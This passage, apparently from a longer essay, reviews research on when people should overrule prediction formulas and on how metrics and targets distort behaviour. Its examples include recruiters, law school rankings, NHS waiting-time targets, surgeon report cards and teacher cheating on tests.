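### When recruiters overrule a test

In practice, institutions often let people overrule a formula's answer. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that did this when hiring for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and recruiters could follow or ignore the rating. The firms cared a lot about how long workers stayed, because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. Workers hired after a location adopted the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

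Recruiters made plenty of exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. People hired by a recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed in the job for 6 or 7 per cent less time. If recruiters made exceptions mainly because they had seen something the test missed, those who made the most should have found better workers. They may have preferred faster workers to loyal ones, but in the six firms with data on output, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these workers got more done per hour.

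Recruiters sometimes passed over a higher-rated applicant one month and hired them later. When recruiters had first hired a red applicant, the yellow and green applicants they had passed over stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red one. When they had first hired a yellow applicant over a green one, the difference in length of stay was only about 4 per cent, and too uncertain to rely on.

The study wasn't an experiment. Its data also didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired because green ones turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues found much the same pattern where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. Recruiters may still be right to overrule the test occasionally. The study compared recruiters who did it a lot with those who did it less, and one who makes two well-chosen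 exceptions a year might do better than either.

The job was also unusually simple, with people working alone on one task. The recruiters didn't supervise the people they hired, so the recruiters had little chance to learn from their mistakes. In harder jobs, an expert may know more that a test misses. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which reviewers' opinions of scientific proposals contained useful information that was missing from the applicants' CVs and other metrics.

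### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the table. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, so a table predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the table, and no designer can list every such accident in advance.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice things like this, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right. Suppose an observer says "this Friday is different" ten times, and Glotz stays at home on three of those Fridays. The observer has noticed something real, because Glotz usually stays at home only one Friday in ten. But someone who follows the observer's advice will be right three times, while someone who follows the table will be right seven times. A person can therefore have useful private information and still make predictions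 worse by acting on it, which may be what happened to some of the recruiters. A broken leg is an easy exception because it settles the question almost by itself, whereas a good feeling about an applicant rarely does.

Some people are better than others at overriding an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examined American bail decisions and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining 10 per cent did better. An institution that records overrides could identify the people who do better and give them more freedom than the rest.

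Dawes also objects to exceptions on grounds of fairness. If a department admits someone with a low score because she has a special talent, it has to reject someone with a higher score, who might have had an equally impressive talent if anybody had looked for it. The exception feels generous because the committee never meets the applicant it rejected to make room.

Experts can also go for years without learning how accurate they are. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may give it worse service and get the small tip he predicted. Admissions tutors see the students they admit do well, partly because of the teaching, and never see how the people they rejected would have done. Dawes suggests that clinicians write down their predictions beforehand, so that they can't remember only the ones that turned out to be right.

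### Numbers as protection from experts

The case for numbers is also political. A prisoner can check whether the board has added up his points correctly, but he can't argue with a psychiatrist's impression of him. Burgess hoped that his table would make parole less subject to political influence as well as more accurate. Porter's history of quantification includes many officials who adopted numbers because they lacked outsiders' trust, and Runciman follows the same tradition in praising rankings that break the private codes of professors and dukes.

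In 1970 Dawes proposed that a committee at his university use a points system to divide fellowship cuts among departments. His colleagues told him that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later they adopted such a system, because they realized they couldn't defend using intuition to take away people's funding. The points were useful even if they weren't especially accurate, because they let a department that lost fellowships see why and made it harder for the committee to protect its friends.

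In her BBC lectures *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that this kind of accountability, with its targets and audits, had made British professionals answer mainly to regulators and ministries rather than to the patients and pupils they served. In her view, professionals spent time building records to defend themselves, and the public trusted them no more for it. She wanted *intelligent accountability*, in which institutions would have some room to govern themselves and would account for their work to people with enough independence and experience to judge it.

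Professionals could respect a system of inspection by their peers, because surgeons, for example, would be judged by someone who understood surgery. But an outsider who suspects that surgeons protect one another may not be reassured by another surgeon's inspection. Simple public numbers could still help uncover a scandal that the inspectors missed, even if the numbers were a poor way to run the hospital day to day.

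In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller makes a related complaint about *metric fixation*, his term for the belief that institutions can and should replace judgement based on experience with standardized numbers, publish the numbers, and attach rewards to them. He still thinks numbers are useful, especially when professionals help to choose them and use them to examine their own work, with no pay or punishment at stake. This is compatible with nearly everything in the prediction studies, where researchers mostly compared numbers with outcomes and didn't pay anyone for raising the numbers.

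### What experts know but can't write down

Muller also relies on the idea of *tacit knowledge*, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we know more than we can tell." An experienced nurse may feel sure that a patient is about to get worse without being able to list the signs. A rule can use only what somebody has written down, so it seems bound to miss this kind of knowledge.

For prediction, this is less of a problem than it sounds. Meehl allowed a clinician's observations to count as data, including her interpretation of a patient's expression. The nurse could record whether she was alarmed as a 1 or a 0, and after a year the hospital could see how much weight that deserved. Many of the specialists who lost to formulas also had years of experience and presumably plenty of tacit knowledge, but it didn't make their final predictions more accurate.

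But the nurse also has to know how to calm the patient and what to tell his daughter. The studies covered predictions with a few possible answers, so they don't show that a formula could do these things better. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

Recht worries that people who defer to an app all day will lose their expertise. If he is right, a successful formula could degrade the information it relies on. The Hodgkin's formula, for example, depended on how well doctors read the biopsies. A hospital using such a formula would need to keep training doctors to read biopsies even after it had stopped letting them combine the readings themselves.

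### Numbers that people have no reason to change

Much of the disagreement between these researchers and the critics of metrics comes from the different kinds of numbers they study. Burgess used facts about a prisoner's past, and the doctors recorded cells on a slide, which patients couldn't change to get a better score. The critics mostly write about waiting times, pass rates and clearance rates, which the people being measured can improve in ways that don't serve the goal.

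A prediction formula can become a target when an institution starts to use it openly. If prisoners learn that a previous job counts in their favour, some will find a friend to say that he employed them. A study of old records can't show how much accuracy the formula would lose as a result. It may predict better than a psychiatrist in its first year and worse ten years later, so those who trust the formula and those who trust the psychiatrist can both be right at different times.

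The division isn't perfectly neat, though. Students have always had reasons to raise their GRE scores, and Dawes still found the scores useful. Applicants in the hiring study had good reason to give the answers they thought an employer would like, yet the benefit of the test seemed to grow over the following quarters, although the later estimates are noisy. The test company kept its algorithm secret, which probably made the right answers hard to guess. With that kind of protection, a score can apparently stay useful even when people have strong reasons to inflate it.

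People can game judgement as well as metrics. An applicant who can't guess the right answers on a questionnaire may still charm an interviewer, flatter a professor or get a letter from a family friend. A comparison of the two methods is unfair if it counts attempts to game the metric but ignores attempts to influence the judge.

### Choosing what to predict

Accuracy matters only after someone has decided what to predict. Dawes admits that a graduate school would like to forecast something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well and which might take 20 years to appear. He used professors' ratings because they were available and strongly affected what job a student got. His formula predicted those ratings better than the committee did, but that doesn't show whether a department should want the students its professors rate highly.

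Numbers can help people separate the question of what they want from the question of which option provides it. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping someone from shooting back, while the American Civil Liberties Union and other opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to achieve, and they settled on stopping power, less serious injury and less danger to bystanders. The experts then rated each bullet on these three qualities. The policymakers couldn't agree how much each quality mattered, so the researchers gave all three equal weight. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

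Equal weights were still a choice about values. They did little harm here, because all but eight of the bullets were worse than some alternative, and any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. But to choose among those eight, the council had to decide how much extra risk of injury it would accept for a better chance of stopping a gunman, and the ballistics experts had no special authority on that trade-off.

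## Do people come to want the number itself?

The two main explanations of how metrics displace goals make different predictions about what people do without a reward. If metrics only change people's incentives, as in the multitask model, people should lose interest in a number once the reward stops, and a number that never carried a reward should barely affect them. If metrics change what people value, as Nguyen claims, people should keep chasing the number after the reward stops and sometimes give up money for it.

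Someone who keeps chasing a number may want it for its own sake, or may be wrong about what it measures. Suppose a hotel stops paying a manager a bonus for high guest survey scores, and she keeps trying to raise them. She may think the scores show how happy her guests are. If so, she should stop once she learns that her staff have been giving guests free drinks in exchange for top marks. If she has come to want the scores themselves, this news won't bother her much.

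| Why she chases the score | If the bonus stops | If chasing it costs her money | If she learns it no longer tracks happy guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the bonus | Stops | Stops | Carries on while the bonus lasts |
| She thinks the score is the goal | Carries on | May carry on | Stops |
| She wants the score itself | Carries on | May carry on | Carries on |

Habit complicates this, as it did for the teachers who lost their bonus. Most of the evidence comes from situations like those in the first two columns, but we would learn most about values from situations like those in the last.

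### Managers who mistake the measure for the strategy

The term *surrogation* comes from accounting research. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on managers' decisions in firms that use performance measures to represent a strategy. They explained surrogation by proposing that people often replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. "Will this make our customers happier?" is hard to answer, so a manager answers "Will this raise the survey score?" instead.

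Choi and colleagues found that surrogation was strongest when managers' pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and weaker when it depended on several. Surrogation continued after the experimenters removed the pay, and even when they changed the pay so that maximizing the measure cost participants money. This is hard to explain if people pursue a measure only because they are paid to. But it fits both of the other explanations, since managers would keep pursuing the score if they thought it was the strategy or if they wanted the score itself.

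In these experiments, using several measures may have helped by reminding people that no single measure was the strategy. Economists recommend using several for a different reason, which is that people are then rewarded for work a single measure misses.

In a second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers looked at whether involving managers in the strategy reduces surrogation. Managers who selected the strategy surrogated less, but taking part in the deliberation alone didn't seem to have the same effect. This gives some support to Nguyen's practice of letting students design their own grading system, provided the students make the decision and aren't just consulted.

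In later experiments, reported in *Surrogation*, the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, or treat the measure as the goal itself, even when their pay didn't depend on it. The experiments also supported the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than resisting it.

Pay may still make surrogation worse by changing what people believe. Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, found that people paid according to one measure distorted their decisions to raise it, and then came to think that the measure influenced the real outcome more than they had thought. They may have been trying to make their beliefs fit their behaviour. When Bentley let people explain their decisions in writing, they distorted less and surrogated less. This suggests one way that bad incentives could lead to something closer to a change of values. A teacher who spends years drilling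 students for a test, for example, has a reason to believe that the test matters.

Surrogation is sometimes deliberate. Researchers who interviewed 27 managers found that executives sometimes design dashboards so that their subordinates will treat the measures as the strategy. Operational managers thought that well-made dashboards improved their performance, although managers who are surrogating are not well placed to judge that.

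Surrogation most resembles Nguyen's application capture, where only the way a person applies her values changes, so the experiments support part of his account. But participants usually work with a strategy they have only just read about, so they have no long-held attachment to lose. An academic who has cared about truth for 20 years may be harder to capture than someone playing a manager for an hour, or easier, because he is exposed to his profession's influence for much longer.

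Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret. Tayler and a co-author use surrogation to explain the scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by cross-selling, the number of products each customer held. Employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Some managers may have believed that more accounts meant better relationships, but the employees who opened these accounts knew that customers didn't want them, so they were probably responding to pressure from their superiors.

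### What counting does to a walk or a book

*The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) studied numbers that carry no reward. In the first of six experiments, 105 students coloured in simple shapes for ten minutes. They all knew that speed and quality didn't affect their payment, but half of them saw a counter showing how many shapes they had finished. Those with the counter coloured more shapes on average (8.7 versus 6.9) but enjoyed it less (4.6 versus 5.1 out of 7). Independent raters also judged their drawings less creative.

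The counter could have reduced people's enjoyment just by interrupting them, so Etkin repeated the experiment with 160 people and showed the comparison group a random letter that changed after each shape. The people with the counter still coloured more and enjoyed it less.

Two experiments used pedometers, which count steps. In one, Etkin offered students a pedometer for the day, and all but four accepted. She gave a comparison group pedometers that were taped shut and told them they were testing the devices for comfort. The students who could see their steps walked more but enjoyed walking less, rating their enjoyment at 4.8 compared with 5.3 for the others. In the other experiment, students with a visible step count also felt less happy and satisfied at the end of the day, even when looking at it was optional.

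The difference in walking is suspiciously large for an effect of seeing a step count. Etkin reports the steps as logarithms, which convert back to a typical count of about 2,900 for the students who could see their steps and 1,100 for those who couldn't. Some students with a sealed pedometer may have worn it carelessly, since they thought they were only testing its comfort.

Etkin's explanation is that counting draws attention to output, which makes a pleasant activity feel like work. To test this, she told some of the 310 students in a reading experiment that reading was useful and educational. Seeing a page count no longer reduced their enjoyment, apparently because reading already felt like work to them. In another test, she told some readers to read as many pages as possible, and the count seemed to make reading more enjoyable, though the evidence was weak. So a step count might make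 a stroll less enjoyable but make marathon training more enjoyable.

She also examined what people do once the number is gone. In an experiment with 236 adults, people read for eight minutes with or without a page count, then for two more minutes without one. In those two minutes, people who had seen the count read 3.75 pages, compared with 4.20 for the others. In the last experiment, 66 students read for eight minutes and then chose whether to keep reading. Of those who could have checked a page count, 27 per cent wanted to continue, compared with 48 per cent of the rest.

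This last result is weaker than Etkin's reported p-value of 0.041 suggests. That value means that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the count had no effect. But her percentages correspond to 9 of 33 students and 16 of 33, and the standard test on those numbers gives about 0.08. Two of her main results on enjoyment also narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The effects on enjoyment are in the same direction throughout, but most of the participants were students, and no experiment lasted longer than a day. Replications by other laboratories over several months would be more informative than another experiment of the same kind.

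If the results hold up, they are a problem for the simplest economic account, because people changed their behaviour in response to a number that earned them nothing. But they don't clearly show that people wanted the number. The readers may have stopped because reading had become a chore, as Etkin thinks, or because they had begun to read for the page count and had no reason to continue without it. She could have tested which was true by offering the count again to the students who stopped. Any who started reading again only when it returned would seem to have been reading for the count, much like John and Shelley with their Fitbits.

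Etkin's results also bear on the objection that people choose their own trackers. Of 104 people she asked, 88 per cent wanted to know their step count, and the group as a whole predicted that knowing it would make walking more enjoyable. Pettinico and Milne (2017), in *Living by the numbers*, also found that people expect numbers to motivate them in several areas of life, although older people were harder to convince. People seem to predict correctly that a count will make them do more but misjudge how it will feel, which fits Millgram's account of how people learn what suits them.

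### Choices that follow the number

Numbers can also change decisions without changing what people say they care about. In *Does counting change what counts?* (2024), Chang, Kirgios and colleagues asked 1,000 people to choose between a cheap hotel and a more expensive one with a better rating. Half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, while the other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of dollar signs. Of those who saw the ratings as numbers, 52 per cent chose the better-rated hotel, compared with only 33 per cent of those who saw the prices as numbers.

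Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*. They registered their plans in advance, ran 21 experiments with over 23,000 people, and found the effect in all 20 that looked for it. In one of these, participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance through the ranks, and the other was more likely to stay. The instructions gave the exact meaning of each verbal description, so participants knew that "almost certain" meant 95 per cent.

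| What participants saw as a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both qualities | 28% |
| Neither quality | 33% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44% |
| Only the chance of staying | 22% |

Participants chose much the same way when both qualities appeared in the same form. When only one was turned into a number, they more often chose whoever did better on it. This resembles Nguyen's example of the humanities professors, whose countable targets crowded out the creativity they also cared about.

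The effect persisted when money was at stake. Participants hired another online worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores on a maths game and an angles game, one shown as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. The maths score predicted trivia performance better than the angles score did. When the maths score was shown as a number, 67 per cent of participants chose the candidate who was better at maths, but only 55 per cent did when the angles score was shown as a number. The second group earned 6 per cent less.

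In a related experiment about restaurants, people were about equally likely to say that cost mattered more than travel time whether they saw cost or travel time as a number. Other participants' choices between the same restaurants had shifted a lot. Nguyen's application capture has a similar structure, but nobody in these experiments had adopted price or travel time as a new value. The influence lasted for one decision, and the researchers could reverse it by swapping which attribute appeared as a number and which as a picture.

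Chang and colleagues think people rely on numbers because they are easy to compare. When they replaced scores like 75 out of 100 with equivalent but awkward ones like 51 out of 68, the effect disappeared. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, but skill with numbers made no clear difference. These results support Nguyen's suspicion about clear numbers much more directly than the earlier findings on fonts and familiar claims do.

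The size of the effect varies a lot. In a nationally representative American sample, 56 per cent gave a dollar to a charity with better finances when its financial score was shown as a number, compared with 26 per cent when the score for culture and community was the number. Among people recruited through adverts on Facebook and Instagram, the figures were 48 and 36 per cent. That version had only 236 participants instead of the planned 1,000, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

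### Law schools and their applicants

Laboratory experiments are too short to show anyone's values changing over a career. Nguyen's favourite evidence from outside the laboratory is *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study of the *U.S. News* law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They conducted more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students, and studied online discussions among law school applicants. *U.S. News* first ranked law schools in 1987 and has done so every year since 1990.

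According to Nguyen's account of the study, law schools used to pursue different missions. Some concentrated on research, some on corporate law and others on serving poor communities nearby. Applicants read about these missions, visited schools and talked to people, which made many of them think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, a school that stuck to a mission the formula didn't measure fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their missions and reorganized their admissions and teaching around the ranking.

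This half of the study mainly shows administrators responding to pressure. A dean who moves scholarship money from poor students to students with high test scores may hate doing it, and Nguyen accepts that administrators could have behaved this way with their values unchanged. The multitask model explains their behaviour well enough.

Nguyen sees the applicants differently. Some had practical reasons to care about rank, because employers care about it, but Espeland and Sauder thought most seemed to care about the rankings directly. These applicants assumed the point was to get into the "best" school and that the list showed which one it was. Nguyen considers this a clear case of value capture. Many of the applicants were young and hadn't yet worked out what they wanted from a legal career, so the ranking may have filled a gap instead of replacing a value they already held.

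The evidence for this is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. People who discuss law school admissions online are probably more interested in rankings than other applicants are. An applicant who writes "I want the best school I can get into" may want the rank itself, or she may be using it as a rough guide to teaching and jobs. She may also know that future employers have seen the same list. The study didn't follow the same people from before they saw the rankings to after. Its comparison with the years before 1987 relies partly on people's memories, and people can easily remember their choices as guided more by their own values than they were.

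In November 2022, Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would stop giving data to *U.S. News*, and most of the other highest-ranked schools followed. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, complained that the ranking penalized schools for helping graduates into public-interest work. We'd expect this from people who had been following a number they didn't believe in. But Yale had come first every year since 1990 and could leave more easily than a school in 60th place.

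*U.S. News* kept ranking the schools that withdrew, using public data. It also changed the formula, cutting the weight of reputation surveys from 40 per cent to 25 and that of entering students' test scores and grades from about 20 per cent to 9. It raised the weight of employment ten months after graduation from 14 per cent to 33, and began giving full credit for graduates in fellowships funded by their own school. In the first ranking under the new formula, in 2023, Yale tied with Stanford for first place.

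A change in a ranking's formula is a useful test of what people want. Suppose the new formula gives less weight to test scores and more to graduates' jobs. A school that responds by moving money from recruiting high scorers to finding jobs for its graduates is following the formula. If it had come to value high test scores for their own sake, it would keep paying for them. An applicant who comes to prefer a school after its rank rises sharply, while its teaching and its graduates' jobs stay the same, may want the rank itself. Researchers would still have to check whether employers had also come to prefer the school, since the higher rank would then have practical value.

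### Governments and the Human Development Index

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number for each country. As Nguyen retells Merry's account, the committee behind the index published it with a long report on how complicated quality of life is, and clearly warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. People largely ignored the report. Governments all over the world came to care a great deal about raising their position, although a higher one brought no concrete reward.

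Nguyen says that the index captured the values of entire governments. The case does show that a ranking can attract a great deal of effort without a formal incentive, but prestige is also a reward. A minister whose country climbs five places can boast about it in an election, and one whose country falls behind a neighbour will have to explain why. Either minister might still privately think that the index is silly.

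Wanting to rise in the index could also be good for a country, because longer lives and more schooling are worth having. We'd have better evidence of capture if governments made choices that raised the index but left people worse off, such as adding a year of school by cutting the quality of every year. Even then, we'd need to know whether ministers did it for the index itself or for the headlines.

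### What a decisive study would measure

The experiments show that metrics affect people through more than pay. People surrogate without a bonus, colour more shapes for a counter and lose money by following the wrong number. There is much less evidence that people come to want the number for its own sake, and it comes mainly from the law school applicants and from people's accounts of their own lives, like Nguyen's. Value capture probably happens to some people, since many describe it in detail and regret it. Nobody has shown how common it is, or how long it lasts once the number disappears.

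The owners of a language app could test whether learners come to want a streak for its own sake. They would first ask new learners why they wanted to learn and how they would know they were succeeding, then give a randomly chosen group a streak counter. Six months later, they would offer everyone in that group a choice between a lesson that teaches more but doesn't count towards the streak and an easy one that does. They would then show these learners good evidence that long streaks don't predict fluency, and offer the same choice again.

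Learners who had mistaken the streak for progress should switch to the better lesson. Those who kept choosing the easy one might be acting out of habit. To test this, the app could break everyone's streak and charge $5 to restore it. Habit might explain doing another easy lesson, but it's a poor explanation for paying to restore a number that the learner knows has nothing to do with her Spanish. The researchers should also test everyone's Spanish and ask again why they are learning it, because a learner could pay the $5 and still care about the language as much as she did at the start.

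## Do patients, pupils and software users lose when work is run by targets?

A patient in an emergency department wants to be treated in time, and has little reason to care whether the manager values short waits for their own sake or just wants to keep his job. To find out whether a target helps her, researchers have to measure her health separately from the number the hospital reports. They have made such independent measurements for several targets in hospitals and schools, but have much less evidence about software firms that set targets for work done with AI.

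### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the English health service began giving its organizations star ratings, which reduced about 50 measures to one published score. A few key targets, several of them about speed, mattered most. Managers of poorly rated organizations risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

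Reported waits in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours there. Between April and June 2004, 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. After the target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent by the end of the year.

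Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland didn't publish star ratings or tie them to managers' jobs, as England did. At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost nobody had been waiting over a year for planned treatment. In the other three countries, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of the patients on waiting lists had waited that long.

Some of the improvement reported in England was not real. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. If times are recorded accurately, a graph of the number of calls at each response time should decline unevenly as times get longer. Theirs had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in that category and others more than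 50 per cent.

Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. During the period when officials measured A&E waits, some hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff. Some made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have kept those ambulances from other emergencies. To meet a 12-hour target for getting emergency patients into a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

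Patients' reports give a rough idea of how much of the A&E improvement was real. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 per cent of their patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. By 2004–05 the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure was 77 per cent. Patients may misremember their waits, but they had no target to meet. If they were right, waits did get shorter, but the official figures for 2004–05 missed about four in five of the waits over four hours.

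The worst harm Bevan and Hood report happened in an eye department that had a target for new patients' waiting times but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A parliamentary committee thought the true number was probably higher. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect, and the department could have met its target without falsifying any records.

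Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the figures. They suspect that the government preferred not to look. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, later said there was "no doubt" the approach worked in bringing down English waits. These views are compatible, since waits could have fallen a lot but by less than the hospitals claimed. Neither view shows whether shorter waits made patients healthier.

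Bevan and Hood want auditors to check the data. They also want inspectors to visit hospitals, sometimes at random, because staff often tell visitors things that don't appear in the statistics. Their example of the limits of statistics is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check on deaths in each practice, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But he seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so Bevan and Hood think he would have kept the number of deaths below the threshold if he had known about the check.

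### Did the four-hour target save lives?

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how the four-hour target affected patients' chances of survival. Hospitals had strong reasons to meet it. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week had to pay about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, but earned only about $140 for treating an average patient.

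The target applied to all of England at once, and there were no systematic records of waits from before it came into force in 2004. So the researchers couldn't compare hospitals with and without it, or the same hospitals before and after. Instead, they looked at how long patients stayed. Without a target, there is no reason for an unusual number of patients to leave just before the four-hour mark, but in England there was a very large spike there. They estimated the smooth curve they would expect without the target, and used the difference to work out how many patients left earlier because of it, and how much earlier.

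On average, the target shortened the stays of the patients it affected by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent. For patients who would otherwise have stayed longer than four hours, the reduction was 59 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to the hospital, since admission ended the wait that the target measured. The extra admissions involved almost no further treatment, so they seem to have been made mainly to meet the target, but they raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatients by about 5 per cent.

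Despite this waste, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among the affected patients. After a year the reduction was only 3 per cent, mainly because many more patients had died by then, so the lives saved were a smaller share of the total. In *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, reports that the share of patients who died within a year fell from 9 per cent to 8.7 per cent, which it estimates meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. That implies about five million affected patients, which is plausible given over 13 million A&E visits a year. The cost per extra year of healthy life was broadly in line with what the health service usually pays.

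Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved these patients. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to separate the two effects. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions but changed their chances of admission about equally, and its effect on deaths varied strongly between these groups. Depending on how crowded the rest of the hospital was, the target changed admissions by different amounts but waits by about the same amount, and its effect on deaths hardly varied. So the shorter waits probably saved the lives, though the researchers say in a VoxEU column that this part of the evidence isn't causal.

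The main estimate also assumes that doctors didn't choose to hurry through patients who were already more likely to survive. If they did, the target would look better than it was. The researchers found little difference between the hurried patients and others in the characteristics that hospitals record, but a doctor can notice that someone looks ill without recording it. They measured only the short-term effect of hurrying, in hospitals that already had computer systems for tracking waits. Their method doesn't count any harm to people elsewhere, such as someone whose operation a hospital cancelled to free up staff.

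Even so, this is much better evidence about patients' health than a count of gamed records. Bevan and Hood listed a peak at four hours among their signs of gaming, and Gruber and colleagues found that patients who left at that peak were less likely to die. Some of the recorded times may have been false, but false records don't reduce deaths, so many patients must have received faster care.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

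In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on bypass surgery, an operation that restores blood flow to the heart. The cards showed how each hospital's or surgeon's patients fared, to help people choose a good one and give bad ones a reason to improve. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined whether patients benefited.

A surgeon can lower her death rate by operating better or by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose she operates on 100 people a year. Ninety of them each have a 1 per cent risk of dying and ten each have an 11 per cent risk, so on average two die and her rate is 2 per cent. If she turns away the ten high-risk patients, her rate drops to 1 per cent. But if those ten each have a 25 per cent risk of dying without the operation, an average of 3.4 of the original 100 people die instead of two.

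Statisticians can adjust for risk, but surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in the data. Bevan and Hood add that when the death rate is only about 2 per cent, one extra death can badly damage a surgeon's results for the year, and that risk adjustment can't fix this. A surgeon who is unsure about a patient therefore has a reason to decline to operate.

Dranove and colleagues avoided the problem by using national Medicare records of elderly patients at risk of heart surgery, whether or not they had an operation. They found that hospitals became more selective. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals did fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that weren't on the report cards. One benefit, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching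 hospitals, which may be better at handling complicated cases.

On balance, care became more expensive and patients did worse, especially the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did harm "at least in the short run". The long-run effect could differ, because over several years surgeons who want a better score might improve their technique, and patients might get better at using the information. Nobody could have detected the harm from the report cards alone, because they left out the people whom surgeons had turned away.

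### Test scores in schools

Some of the clearest evidence of cheating comes from schools. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for it in Chicago, where low scores could put a school on probation. They searched for classes whose marks jumped one year and fell back the next, and for suspicious answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers to hard questions. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that even fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how many cheated.

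The school district then let them check their method by retesting some classes under closer supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected. In other classes with large gains but no strange answers, pupils kept most of the improvement. So some teachers had faked their results while others had taught their pupils something, and no one could tell them apart by the original scores.

Two randomized trials tested what pupils learn when teachers are paid for results. In one, reported in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman offered teachers in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, bonuses based on their pupils' average improvement in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in these schools were ahead of those in comparison schools by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. A gain of that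 size would put a typical pupil ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group in mathematics and 57 per cent in language. Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus, and on unfamiliar questions that tested understanding. These gains are hard to explain by drilling alone.

*Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, reports a very different result from Kenya. A programme there gave primary-school teachers prizes based on their pupils' exam results and penalised teachers for pupils who didn't take the exam. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams, and the gains didn't last after the programme ended. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. The programme doesn't seem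 to have harmed pupils or helped them learn much.

The most informative study follows pupils into adult life. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming and colleagues studied Texas high schools in the 1990s, when the state rated schools partly by how many pupils passed its exams. Pupils at schools in danger of getting the lowest rating did better on the exams. They were also more likely to finish a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25.

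Other Texas schools were safe from the lowest rating but had a chance of a higher one. Pressure to reach it had no overall benefit, and pupils with low scores went on to get much less education and earn less. These schools classified more of their weak pupils as needing special education, which kept their results out of the rating. A school with few failing pupils could raise its pass rate a lot by exempting them, but a school with many had to teach them.

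### Twice as much code

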